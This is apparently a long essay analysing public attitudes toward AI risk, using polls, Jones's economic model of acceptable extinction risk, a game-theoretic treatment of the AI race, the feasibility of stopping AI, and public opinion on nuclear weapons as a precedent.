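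The theory can explain why the same people often disagree with each other about several unrelated hazards, but its record in surveys is mixed. Critics, notably the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, found that measures of worldview usually explained less than a tenth of the differences in perceived risk between people. Dan Kahan and his colleagues got clearer results by studying how people respond to new information. When they gave Americans a balanced description of nanotechnology, which few had heard of, the opinions of people with different worldviews diverged.

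For AI, Flanders and Nungsari cite research in which individualism and egalitarianism did influence attitudes. Their own results suggest that values alone don't predict people's views of AI very well. They grouped respondents into 11 types by their values and social position, without using any answers about AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged from 49.1 percent to 62.2 percent across the types. Secular reasoning was associated with a more favourable view in one type and, less certainly, with a less favourable view in another.

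Republicans and Democrats changed places on AI after 2021, which is a harder problem for the theory. Worldviews are supposed to be stable, so they can't by themselves explain a reversal within five years. A defender of the theory could reply that AI's meaning has changed, from a threat to traditional life to a project of large companies and a Republican president. That may well be right, but then whatever changed the meaning would explain most of the reversal, and party cues are a more direct candidate for that than worldviews.

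### From ordinary risks to extinction

Almost all of this research concerns harms short of human extinction. Biały and colleagues found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, was "almost absent" from the empirical studies they reviewed. Their search ended in March 2025, and some newer surveys ask about it.

Starr's method cannot be used for extinction risk. It relies on accident records, and nobody would survive an extinction to record it. It also requires behaviour that reflects a decision about the risk. People can make themselves safer by not driving, but a person who gives up ChatGPT loses all of its benefit and barely lowers the chance of extinction, because the companies will carry on. Someone who would vote to shut down every AI laboratory could therefore still sensibly use a chatbot. Personal use shows that people like the product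 at its price, but it is almost no evidence of whether they accept the risk to humanity.

The rating studies apply better to extinction risk, since respondents can rate an event that has never happened. Dread predicts demand for strict regulation, and Americans do want AI regulated. But dread does not seem to make an issue a political priority, and Coleman and colleagues found that people's concern about extinction grows far more slowly than the number of lives at stake. A rating scale can't correct for that, because a respondent who gives the top rating to a disaster that kills a million people can't give a higher one to a disaster that kills eight billion.

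In *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, Cole and Withey (1981) reviewed the work of psychologists, sociologists and political scientists and doubted that anyone could identify a socially acceptable threshold of risk. Economists can get around this problem by assuming what people value and calculating the risk that would then be worth taking.

### How much risk would be worth it?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, made this calculation for AI in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). The numbers used here come from the working paper. In his simpler model, a society chooses how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Consumption per person starts at c₀ and grows at a rate g, so it reaches c = c₀ × e^(gT). Each year of running the AI also carries a risk d that everyone dies, so the chance of survival is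 e^(−dT). If humanity survives, everyone enjoys consumption c from then on.

Let u(c) be the well-being that a person gets from a year of life with consumption c, with death counting as zero. Society wants to maximise e^(−dT) × u(c). Running the AI slightly longer costs d × u(c), the risk of losing everything. It gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra well-being from one more unit of consumption. Society should stop when the two are equal. Dividing both by c × u′(c) gives

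d × v(c) = g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, because people's choices imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. As people get richer, staying alive matters more to them relative to another dollar, so v rises. With g = 10 percent and d = 1 percent, society should stop when v reaches 10.

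How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure by relative risk aversion. Set today's consumption at 1. If relative risk aversion is 1, well-being is logarithmic, and u(c) and v(c) both equal 6 + ln c. Then v reaches 10 when ln c reaches 4, which requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴ ≈ 55. At 10 percent growth that takes 4/0.1 = 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent.

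If relative risk aversion is 2, well-being is u(c) = 7 − 1/c and v(c) = 7c − 1. v reaches 10 when c = 11/7 ≈ 1.57. That takes ln(1.57)/0.1 ≈ 4.5 years, and the chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.045), or 96 percent. Both results match those in the working paper, which also covers a risk aversion of 3.

| Relative risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of survival |
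|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 67% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 96% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 98% |

The two formulas for well-being differ in how much great wealth adds. With logarithmic well-being, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, however rich people already are. With a risk aversion of 2, well-being today is 6 and can never exceed 7. Even unlimited wealth would then improve life by only a sixth, so it makes little sense to risk lives for a chance at it.

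The results are just as sensitive to the risk. At d = 2 percent, d × v starts at 12 percent, more than the 10 percent gained from growth, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones calls his two values for d "completely made up", and he chose 10 percent growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

One can instead put the public's own estimate into the model. In 2023 the median American adult gave a 15 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 0.2 percent a year, and with v at 6 the risk would be worth taking if AI added about 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. That would be a very large increase, since the American economy has grown by about 2 percent per person in a typical year, but it is less than many AI companies promise. A person could accept AI on these terms while believing that it has a real chance of killing everyone. Few people calculate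 this way, though, and the many who expect AI to leave them worse off have no reason to accept any risk.

### When AI also saves lives

Jones's second model allows for AI that cures diseases. It treats extinction as a one-time risk when society adopts AI, and compares the result with ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. With a risk aversion of 2, well-being in each year is again 7 − 1/c. The model discounts future well-being by 2 percent a year, half of which reflects a death rate of 1 percent a year.

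Adding up all future years gives 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 without AI. With AI and 10 percent growth, it gives 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 ≈ 342. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 325/342, or about 4.9 percent. Immediate infinite consumption would raise that limit only to 7.1 percent.

Suppose AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. Each year then counts only 1.5 percent less than the one before, and the total becomes 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 ≈ 458. The acceptable risk rises to 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent. Extra money soon does little to improve people's lives, but they continue to benefit from extra years, which extinction would take away.

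The German public seems to share some of this reasoning. Respondents rated medical diagnosis and better health among the three most useful of the 71 scenarios that Brauner and colleagues tested. Promises to cure cancer may therefore do more to win acceptance for AI than promises of wealth. Jones's case for taking a large risk also depends mostly on such medical benefits, and nobody knows whether AI will double human lifespans.

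### Whose risk, and whose decision?

The model includes future generations, but in the simpler version they don't affect the result because everyone who would ever live shares both the danger and the higher consumption. In the second version, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth. In Jones's example with infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 2, the limit falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and it approaches zero as the future comes to count as much as the present.

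With longer lives, the limit instead rises to 91 percent, which few people would endorse. It rises this far because the model adds up well-being across everyone alive. If the number of births stays the same and people live twice as long, the population eventually doubles, and a world with twice as many people counts as twice as good. An equal chance of extinction or doubled lifespans is then as good as taking no risk. Someone who thinks that humanity's survival matters beyond the sum of individual lives will reject this calculation.

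Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people would consider extinction worse, and Jones notes that this could lower the acceptable risk. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

The model has one decision-maker who stands in for everyone. The blogger harsimony, in a post proposing changes to the model, called the assumption that society can decide collectively about AI "a big if". Even if it could, people would disagree about how long to run the AI. Under Jones's formula for a risk aversion of 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, a person with half the average consumption has a v of 2.5 and, at an annual risk of 1 percent, would want to run the AI for about 11 years. A person with twice the average has a v of 13 and would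 not want to start. Both results assume that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, the poorer person would have little reason to accept the risk either.

Jones's model does not require anyone's consent. If average well-being rises enough, the decision-maker may take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, including people who object and children who can't. Starr's factor of 1,000 was unreliable, but there is good reason to think that people mind a risk more when someone else imposes it on them. In Jones's main example, counting an imposed risk just twice as heavily as a chosen one has the same effect as doubling d from 1 to 2 percent, and the decision-maker would then leave the AI off.

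## The belief that AI cannot be stopped

Most Americans want to slow AI down, but most also expect someone to build superhuman AI. People who think a technology cannot be stopped may accept it without approving of it, which could explain some of the public's acceptance of AI. The belief that AI cannot be stopped could be wrong, or it could come true because enough people hold it.

### What people want

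In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll gave Americans four options for what U.S. AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. The other 23 percent chose another option or gave no answer.

In Politico's poll earlier that month, 48 percent wanted to pause AI development, 31 percent wanted it to continue and 22 percent didn't know, according to Blaze Media. The published results include no option to slow down, so people who wanted a slower pace apparently had to choose between pausing, continuing and "don't know". That may explain why support for a halt looks higher than in Quinnipiac's poll. If everyone in Quinnipiac's 30 percent would choose a pause, fewer than four in ten of those who wanted to slow down would have to join them to reach 48 percent. CBS News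 polled a few days after Politico and found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

Support for a pause seems to be similar in other Western countries. The Russian news site 72news.ru gives Politico's figures as 50.8 percent for Britain, 50.2 for Canada, 48.3 for France, 47.7 for the United States and 45.1 for Germany. It says these are the shares of people who see risks in uncontrolled development, but the American figure matches the 48 percent who wanted a pause, so the others are probably pause figures too. For Spain it reports only that 39.8 percent wanted development to continue. The poll had 12,407 respondents, or about 2,070 per country, so gaps of three points or less could be due to chance. It did not include China, the country that matters most to arguments about an AI race.

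*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a more detailed American survey, which the Future of Life Institute sponsored that autumn. In it, 64 percent of 2,000 adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The same share thought developers should either wait for such proof before building superhuman AI or never build it, and 30 percent of all respondents chose "never". Only 5 percent wanted superhuman AI developed as quickly as possible.

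The institute saw a "clear mandate" for strong, independent oversight, which is what it campaigns for. The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), suggest that support for a pause is softer than 64 percent implies. Respondents could support more than one policy, and regulating AI like software was more popular than the pause, although software makers can usually sell a product without first proving it safe. Since both policies had at least 64 percent support, at least 28 percent of adults must have supported both. A year later, over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, as Mousicos reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

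### What people expect

In the institute's survey, 75 percent expected someone to develop expert-level AI, which matches skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and 15 percent expected something to prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67 and 23 percent. About half thought expert-level AI would arrive with minimal safeguards.

Some people clearly want expert-level AI held back but expect it to arrive with few safeguards, though the published figures don't show how many. Fifty-seven percent thought it should be held back until it is proven safe, or permanently. If half expected minimal safeguards, at least 7 percent must have held both views. If the two answers were unrelated, about 28 percent did.

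The survey may also overstate how inevitable people find advanced AI. Before they answered, respondents read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were actively working on expert-level AI, which probably made success seem more likely. But the 23 percent who expected something to prevent superhuman AI included people who thought the technology would fall short, so fewer than 23 percent expected governments to stop it.

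Other polls have found that most Americans have little confidence in the government's handling of AI. In May 2026, two-thirds thought that US policy would probably or certainly not ensure appropriate use of AI (CBS News, 2026). Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 percent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a share that has hardly changed since 2023.

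None of these pollsters asked whether governments could stop AI if they tried. People who distrust today's officials might think that other officials would succeed, and people who expect superhuman AI might expect it only because they think nobody in power wants to prevent it. A more useful survey would ask whether the United States could stop its own companies, whether the United States and China together could stop everyone else, and whether either government will try. Many people might think that both are possible but that neither government will try.

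Daniel Colson, director of the AI Policy Institute, which advocates caution, inferred from its June 2024 polling that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option". That poll, described in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, measured people's preferences, not whether they thought AI could be stopped. In January 2025 the institute asked people to choose between a ban on more powerful AI and no regulation at all. According to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 48 percent chose the ban and 18 percent chose no regulation. Given only those two options, people could choose the ban without believing it would work.

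### Liking what seems certain

Rationalization means coming to like an outcome, or to mind it less, because it seems certain. When people can't change an unwelcome future, they can make it less unpleasant to think about by changing their opinion of it.

The psychologists Kay, Jimenez and Jost tested this in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002). Before the 2000 American presidential election, they surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and people with no party, and varied what each person read about George W. Bush's and Al Gore's chances of winning. Partisans found a candidate's victory more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if they opposed him. People with no party did not. In a second experiment, 203 students found a large change in tuition fees more desirable when it seemed more likely, but not a small one. People seem to rationalize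 only outcomes they care about.

In three field studies published in 2018, Kristin Laurin compared people's attitudes just before and just after an expected change took effect, a gap of days. San Franciscans became more favourable to a ban on plastic water bottles once it was in force, and Americans became more favourable to Donald Trump's presidency once he had taken office. After Ontario restricted smoking in places such as parks and restaurant patios, smokers remembered having smoked less in those places. Most people can't learn within a few days whether a policy works, so these shifts can't easily be explained by experience of its benefits.

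People react differently to a change when it is certain than when it is only likely. In 2012 Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told some people that a lower speed limit would definitely come into force, and others that it probably would but still might not. Compared with a control group, people in the first group liked the limit more and people in the second liked it less. Psychologists call the second response reactance, a defence of a freedom that seems to be under threat. Telling people that superhuman AI is very likely, but that governments could still prevent it, might therefore increase opposition.

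### Disliking it and giving up

People can also stop resisting without changing their minds. The best evidence comes from research on digital privacy. In 2015, Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper reported a telephone survey of about 1,500 American internet users. Fifty-eight percent agreed that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little control over it.

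Ninety-one percent of respondents rejected the idea that a discount was a fair exchange for collecting information about them without their knowledge. They kept using services that tracked them because they saw no practical way to avoid it. Marketers had long argued instead that people willingly trade their data for discounts and free services.

In a 2019 article, Draper and Turow called this state digital resignation and argued that companies cultivate it. Long privacy policies and confusing settings make people feel that they can't control their data, while friendly language discourages anger. Companies benefit from resignation because resigned customers look the same as willing ones in sales figures. AI companies could benefit in the same way when their leaders describe ever more capable systems as inevitable, even if the leaders sincerely believe it.

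### Telling the two apart

An experiment could separate rationalization from resignation, which usage figures can't do. Researchers could randomly assign people to three groups, telling one that superhuman AI is certain, another that it is likely but still preventable, and the third nothing about its prospects. They could then measure how much people like the idea of superhuman AI, how dangerous they think it is, and whether they take a real step such as writing to a representative.

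| Response to hearing that AI is coming | Attitude to AI | Effort to stop it | If a credible way to stop it then appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | More favourable | Falls | Effort stays low at first |
| Resignation | Unchanged | Falls | Effort recovers |
| Reactance | Less favourable | Rises | Effort stays high |

Existing polls fit resignation better than rationalization, though none was designed to test either. AI did not take effect on a single date, but ChatGPT's release in late 2022 comes closest. Concern in Pew's surveys jumped the following year, when rationalization should have lowered it. Use has also grown alongside worry. Fox News reported that in December 2025, 48 percent of voters used AI at least monthly, up six points from June, and 63 percent were extremely or very worried about it, up seven points from two years earlier.

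In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Bryson Gillette asked respondents which of 16 things AI could already do, and grouped the respondents by how many they got right.

| Score on AI's current abilities | Expect someone to develop superhuman AI | Expect something to prevent it | Call potential extinction a good reason not to develop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (12–16 correct) | 77% | 15% | 79% |
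| Moderate (8–11) | 66% | 24% | 65% |
| Low (0–7) | 54% | 31% | 48% |

The first group objected most, whereas they should have objected least if expecting superhuman AI made people like it. But people who know more about AI may have other reasons both to expect it and to fear it, which could hide some rationalization. Careless respondents also tend to score low and give less decided answers, which alone would produce part of the pattern.

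The evidence for resignation is also incomplete. These surveys show dislike and low expectations, but they don't measure whether people have stopped trying, and most people may never have tried.

### The race argument

Political leaders who oppose a pause often say that their rivals would not stop. President Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." By 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft had both cited China as a reason to keep going, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

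A simple game shows when the argument holds. Two countries each choose whether to pause or race, without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is what country A gets, and the second is what country B gets. Higher numbers are better.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Reassuring each country that the other will pause doesn't help, because a country that was certain of this would still do better by racing.

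The payoff of 4 applies only if winning is safe. An AI system that escapes human control would also endanger the country that built it. Suppose a lone winner has a 62.5 percent chance of getting 4 and otherwise gets nothing. Winning is then worth 0.625 × 4 = 2.5 on average.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best choice depends on what B does. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 2.5 by racing, so it pauses too. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing, so it races. Neither country would regret pausing if the other paused, or racing if the other raced, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

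Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will pause. On average, pausing is worth 3p + (1 − p) to A and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), so pausing is better when p is above two-thirds. If both governments put the chance at one half, pausing is worth 2 and racing 2.25, so both race. Each then sees its doubts confirmed, although both would have paused if they had put the chance at 70 percent.

A belief that AI is unstoppable can cause a race in this way even when both countries would rather avoid one. The public can contribute too. American voters who think China will never stop have little reason to demand a pause, which leaves politicians little reason to propose one. Chinese officials would then see the United States racing and could conclude that it will never stop either.

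### When the game changes

The second table includes the danger only for a lone winner, but a system beyond human control would also threaten the country that had paused. Multiplying all the payoffs that involve racing by 0.625 gives each country 1.25 if both race and 0.625 if it pauses alone. A then needs to be only about 56 percent confident that B will pause.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue the extreme case, in which any country that builds superintelligence kills everyone. Every outcome with a race is then worth zero, and a country loses nothing by pausing even if its rival carries on. Disagreement about whether a pause is realistic may therefore come from disagreement about how dangerous the technology is. The payoffs in the first table will seem right to someone who considers a takeover far-fetched, but someone who expects one will see nothing to gain from racing.

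Even in a prisoner's dilemma, countries can keep to a pause if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each can see what the other did and would respond to cheating by racing from then on. A country that cheats gets 4 points instead of 3 in that round, then 2 instead of 3 in every later round. If it gives each round at least half the weight of the one before, it does at least as well by keeping to the pause. Such a pause requires reliable inspection, which countries have managed for some nuclear weapons. It also requires later rounds. If a brief lead in AI could settle the contest for good, the threat of retaliation would not deter cheating.

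The game treats each country as a single player, although several companies compete within both the United States and China. Competition between domestic companies is an easier problem than competition between countries, because a government can regulate the companies on its own territory but not a foreign state.

### Do voters accept the race argument?

The CBS News poll of September 2026 found that Americans wanted AI development to slow down and also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. Both are possible if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough for the United States to slow down and stay ahead. The two goals conflict if China is close behind and won't slow down. Many Americans may want a pause only if China joins, which is a sensible strategy in the second game, but the poll did not ask about conditions.

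When pollsters make people choose, safety wins easily.

| Poll | Chose caution | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026, in The Straits Times | 73%: ensure safe and responsible development | 23%: stay ahead of the rest of the world |
| Fox News, December 2025, voters | About 80%: develop carefully to manage risks | About 20%: advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China |
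| AI Policy Institute, June 2024, voters, in TIME | 50%: use the US lead to stop any country building powerful AI | 23%: build it as fast as possible to outpace China |

Few people will vote against "safe", "responsible" or "careful", so these results probably exaggerate the public's willingness to fall behind. The AI Policy Institute also tested the argument more directly in a September 2023 poll. According to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*, it used five different questions to present the case that "we" should have superintelligence before China, and majorities rejected it each time.

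Support for human control of AI also exceeded support for competing with China when people rated the two goals separately. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which eight in ten respondents wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half considered competing with China extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher who took part in the survey, objected to the reasoning that "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

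Most Americans aren't confident that the United States will win the AI race. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reported that only 15 percent were confident the country would have the most advanced AI in a decade. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, reported by The Pulse of NH, 30 percent saw a big chance that AI's growth would lead to American dominance in the technology. People who expect their country to lose have less to gain from racing, but they may be more afraid of what the winner will do.

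The most relevant experiment predates ChatGPT. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for what is now the Centre for the Governance of AI. They randomly assigned people to read a nationalist case for staying ahead of China, a warning about an arms race, an appeal to humanity's common interest, or no argument. Respondents then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

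On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. Their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so most did not see investment and cooperation as alternatives. The nationalist message barely changed opinions. Only the warning about an arms race had a clear effect, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 percent.

CBS News found much the same combination of wishes eight years later, which suggests that it is a lasting feature of American opinion. The experiment should be repeated, though, because its participants read one short text about military uses at a time when few of them had used a chatbot and China's AI industry was much less prominent in American politics.

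### Is AI really unstoppable?

People who call AI inevitable can mean that someone will build superintelligence eventually, or that nothing can delay it by even ten years. The first claim is much easier to defend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Even if he is right, this does not determine when superintelligence will be built or how much safety research will be done first.

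The argument that AI cannot be stopped rests largely on the number of developers and the cost of becoming one. Companies in several countries are building advanced AI, so one that stops may just fall behind the others. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it. The cost of entry is also falling. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. States that value AI as a weapon also have a reason to continue in secret, and software is easier to hide than a missile silo.

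Developers still need enormous numbers of advanced chips to train the most capable AI systems, and these chips are hard to make or hide. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A few governments could therefore limit who trains the largest models if they agreed to do so.

Such a limit would become less effective as the computing power needed to build a dangerous system fell. Suppose a treaty held everyone to a thousandth of what is needed today. If the requirement halved every eight months, it would reach the limit after about ten halvings, or a little under seven years. The limit would fail sooner if there were smuggling or algorithms improved faster, and last longer if regulators kept lowering it. Seven years is a long time in this field, though too short for anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence forever.

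People who think AI can be stopped also point to technologies that governments have restrained, such as human cloning. The comparison is weaker if those technologies offered less profit or military power than AI does.

The pace of AI development also depends on political choices. The Trump administration has eased federal permitting for data centers, while Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in June 2026 to pause their construction, according to NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026). Investors evidently think such choices matter. After the Democrats' victory in the November midterms, Nvidia's shares fell 9.3 percent and those of AMD, another chip designer, fell 17.3 percent. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that "Superintelligence is arriving" but urged the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable,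 according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Even a successful policy might take years to show results. Praveen Agrawal, the head of OakNorth bank's operations in India, told NDTV that data centers already under construction should allow model upgrades to continue as planned through 2028, and that limits on new ones would mainly affect projects planned for later. If he is right, voters could win a moratorium on new data centers and still see AI improve for two more years, and many would conclude that nothing can stop it.

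## How publics have lived with nuclear weapons

Living with nuclear weapons is the closest precedent for living with advanced AI. Many people have expected these weapons to end civilization, and governments have kept them for about eighty years. American pollsters began asking about them in August 1945. Most Americans have said when asked that they feared nuclear war, but they seldom thought about it otherwise, and very few tried to do anything about it. For a few years, though, they ranked war as the country's most urgent problem, which they have never done with AI.

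### From Hiroshima to the Cuban missile crisis

Americans first knew the atomic bomb as the weapon that ended a war. As Japan was surrendering, a Gallup poll found that 85 percent approved of using it on Japanese cities and 10 percent disapproved. That October, 2 percent named controlling the atomic bomb as the most important problem for the coming year, while 42 percent named jobs. Lyons's *Facing Fear in America* reports that a slim majority also thought the country could develop some protection against atomic bombs.

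Approval of the bombings had fallen to 53 percent by 1990 and stood at 57 percent in 2005. Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* reports that only 35 percent now call them justified, while 31 percent call them not justified and a third are unsure. Gallup's surveys never recorded more than 6 percent with no opinion, so much of the latest drop may come from how Pew asked the question. Approving of the bomb's use in 1945 also did not mean wanting to use it again. In August 1950, when American-led forces faced possible defeat in Korea, Gallup found 60 percent against using it there and 28 percent in favour.

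By then the Soviet Union had its own bomb. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) compiles answers to a Gallup question about how likely another world war was. Most people assumed such a war would be nuclear.

| Date | Expected a world war within five years | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| March 1951 | 76% | China had entered the Korean War |
| October 1953 | 56% | The fighting in Korea had stopped |
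| August 1959 | 19% | Relations with Moscow were improving |
| September 1961 | 53% | Crisis over Berlin |
| April 1963 | 24% | Six months after the Cuban missile crisis |
| June 1965 | 34% | American escalation in Vietnam |

Changes in the share of people who expected war are more reliable than the levels, because the levels depend on how the question is worded. Mueller (1979), in *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, found that when a pollster in the mid-1940s offered the answer "a fairly good chance to avoid it", fewer people expected war within 25 or 30 years than had expected it within 10 years under the usual wording.

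Mueller also compared 160 poll results on expectations of war, from 1947 to 1963, with the prominence of hostile and conciliatory moves on the front page of the New York Times. The number of years each question covered explained 70 percent of the variation in the results, since more people expect a war within fifty years than within one. Adding measures of international events raised this to 90 percent. People's expectations therefore followed the news quite closely, even though few could have judged the military balance themselves.

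People also became more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war. According to Fiske's *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), about 40 percent rated their chances as poor in the 1950s, and about 70 percent did by the early 1980s. In a Gallup poll a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, 52 percent rated their chances as poor and only 5 percent as very good.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, most people seem to have carried on as normal. The National Opinion Research Center interviewed residents of two Illinois communities that spring and reinterviewed 547 of them between 27 October and 4 November. The share who had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the past week rose from 28 to 65 percent. But only 4 percent had done anything to make themselves safer, and the share who had thought about death fell from 37 to 29 percent. Smith concludes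 that the public was worried but did not panic.

That conclusion probably understates the fear at its height. The two governments reached a settlement on 28 October, the day after interviewing began, so most respondents would have answered after the danger had passed. Two communities in Illinois also can't represent people living near likely targets. Still, public attention faded quickly. In national polls, Cuba accounted for 31 percent of mentions of the country's most important problem in November 1962 and 3 percent by September 1963.

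### The lull after 1963

In September 1963 the Senate ratified a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Public interest in nuclear weapons then fell sharply. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that 64 percent of Americans listed war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 percent did in 1965. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its earlier conventions, but it disbanded in the spring of 1964 when only 25 turned up.

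Weapons programmes did not slow down after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it, but did so underground. Before the treaty, radioactive strontium from the tests had turned up in milk and wheat, so parents had reason to worry about what their children ate. The treaty ended most of that contamination, but it did not remove any warheads.

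The polls only partly support the idea that people stopped ranking nuclear war highly because they thought it had become less likely. In 1959, when war topped the list of problems, between 19 and 31 percent expected a world war within five years. In June 1965, when it had almost dropped off the list, 34 percent did. A problem can evidently fall in people's priorities without seeming any less likely, because another concern has displaced it.

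By the late 1960s, Americans' attention had shifted from nuclear war to Vietnam. When asked in 1969 to name the two or three most important problems, 63 percent mentioned the Vietnam War and 2 percent mentioned the danger of nuclear war. Activists' attention shifted too. When the board of SANE, the leading disarmament group, met in July 1966, nuclear tests and disarmament were item nine on an agenda that was otherwise about Vietnam.

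### Why people feared the weapons but kept them

Deterrence gave people a reason to keep weapons they were afraid of. In the simplest version of the argument, a government should attack only if its expected gain is greater than the loss it would suffer from retaliation multiplied by the probability of retaliation. If retaliation would destroy the attacker's society, even a small chance of it should be enough to prevent war. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, made this argument official policy in the 1960s under the name "assured destruction". Someone who accepted the argument could be terrified of nuclear war and still believe that disarming unilaterally would make war more likely.

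Support for deterrence also grew firmer with every year that passed without a nuclear war. But eighty years without one are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would be 0.99^80, or about 45 percent. The record is strong evidence only against much higher risks, such as 3.7 percent a year, at which the chance of avoiding war for that long would be about 5 percent.

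The weapons were also far from daily life, in silos and submarines, and their names came from mythology and American history, such as Poseidon and Minuteman. Meanwhile, officials promoted nuclear power as the source of a prosperous future, and Boyer suggests that this hopeful image of the atom partly displaced the frightening one.

Secrecy and technical language discouraged people from joining the debate. A small group of civilian strategists, most of them unknown to the public, worked out nuclear policy using classified data and game theory. Citizens who wanted to object could always be told that they lacked the facts. This probably left people feeling more powerless than reassured.

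### Were people numb?

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, and in the 1960s he described how they had shut down their feelings to keep functioning, which he called psychic numbing. He then applied the idea to everyone living under the threat of nuclear war. People normally find some comfort in expecting their children, their work or nature to outlast them. Nuclear war would destroy these too, and Lifton thought people deadened their feelings because they could not face the loss.

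The theory tries to explain why people seldom worried about a nuclear war they thought could well kill them. Fiske, who reviewed more than 50 surveys and experiments, cites a Pittsburgh survey in which people on average saw a one-in-three chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes. Most didn't expect to survive one, so they were in effect giving themselves about a one-in-three chance of being killed by it. A patient given the same odds by a doctor would be very upset, yet most adults said they seldom worried about nuclear war.

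But numbing can't easily explain why attention rose and fell so much. The public was alarmed in 1961 and 1982 but largely silent in 1971, though annihilation was possible in all three years. Boyer makes this objection, though he thinks events may have strengthened or weakened the tendency to go numb. Mueller's finding is also hard to reconcile with Lifton's account, because people who had shut out the subject should not have adjusted their expectations so readily to the news.

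A simpler explanation is that most people rarely think about any political issue and saw nothing useful they could do about this one. Fiske found that antinuclear activists held only somewhat stronger opinions than other Americans. They differed mainly in thinking about nuclear war more often and believing that citizens could help prevent it. If non-activists were right that their letters and marches would change nothing, it was reasonable for them to stay calm and do nothing. She also suggests that frightened researchers may have assumed everyone else was suppressing the same fear.

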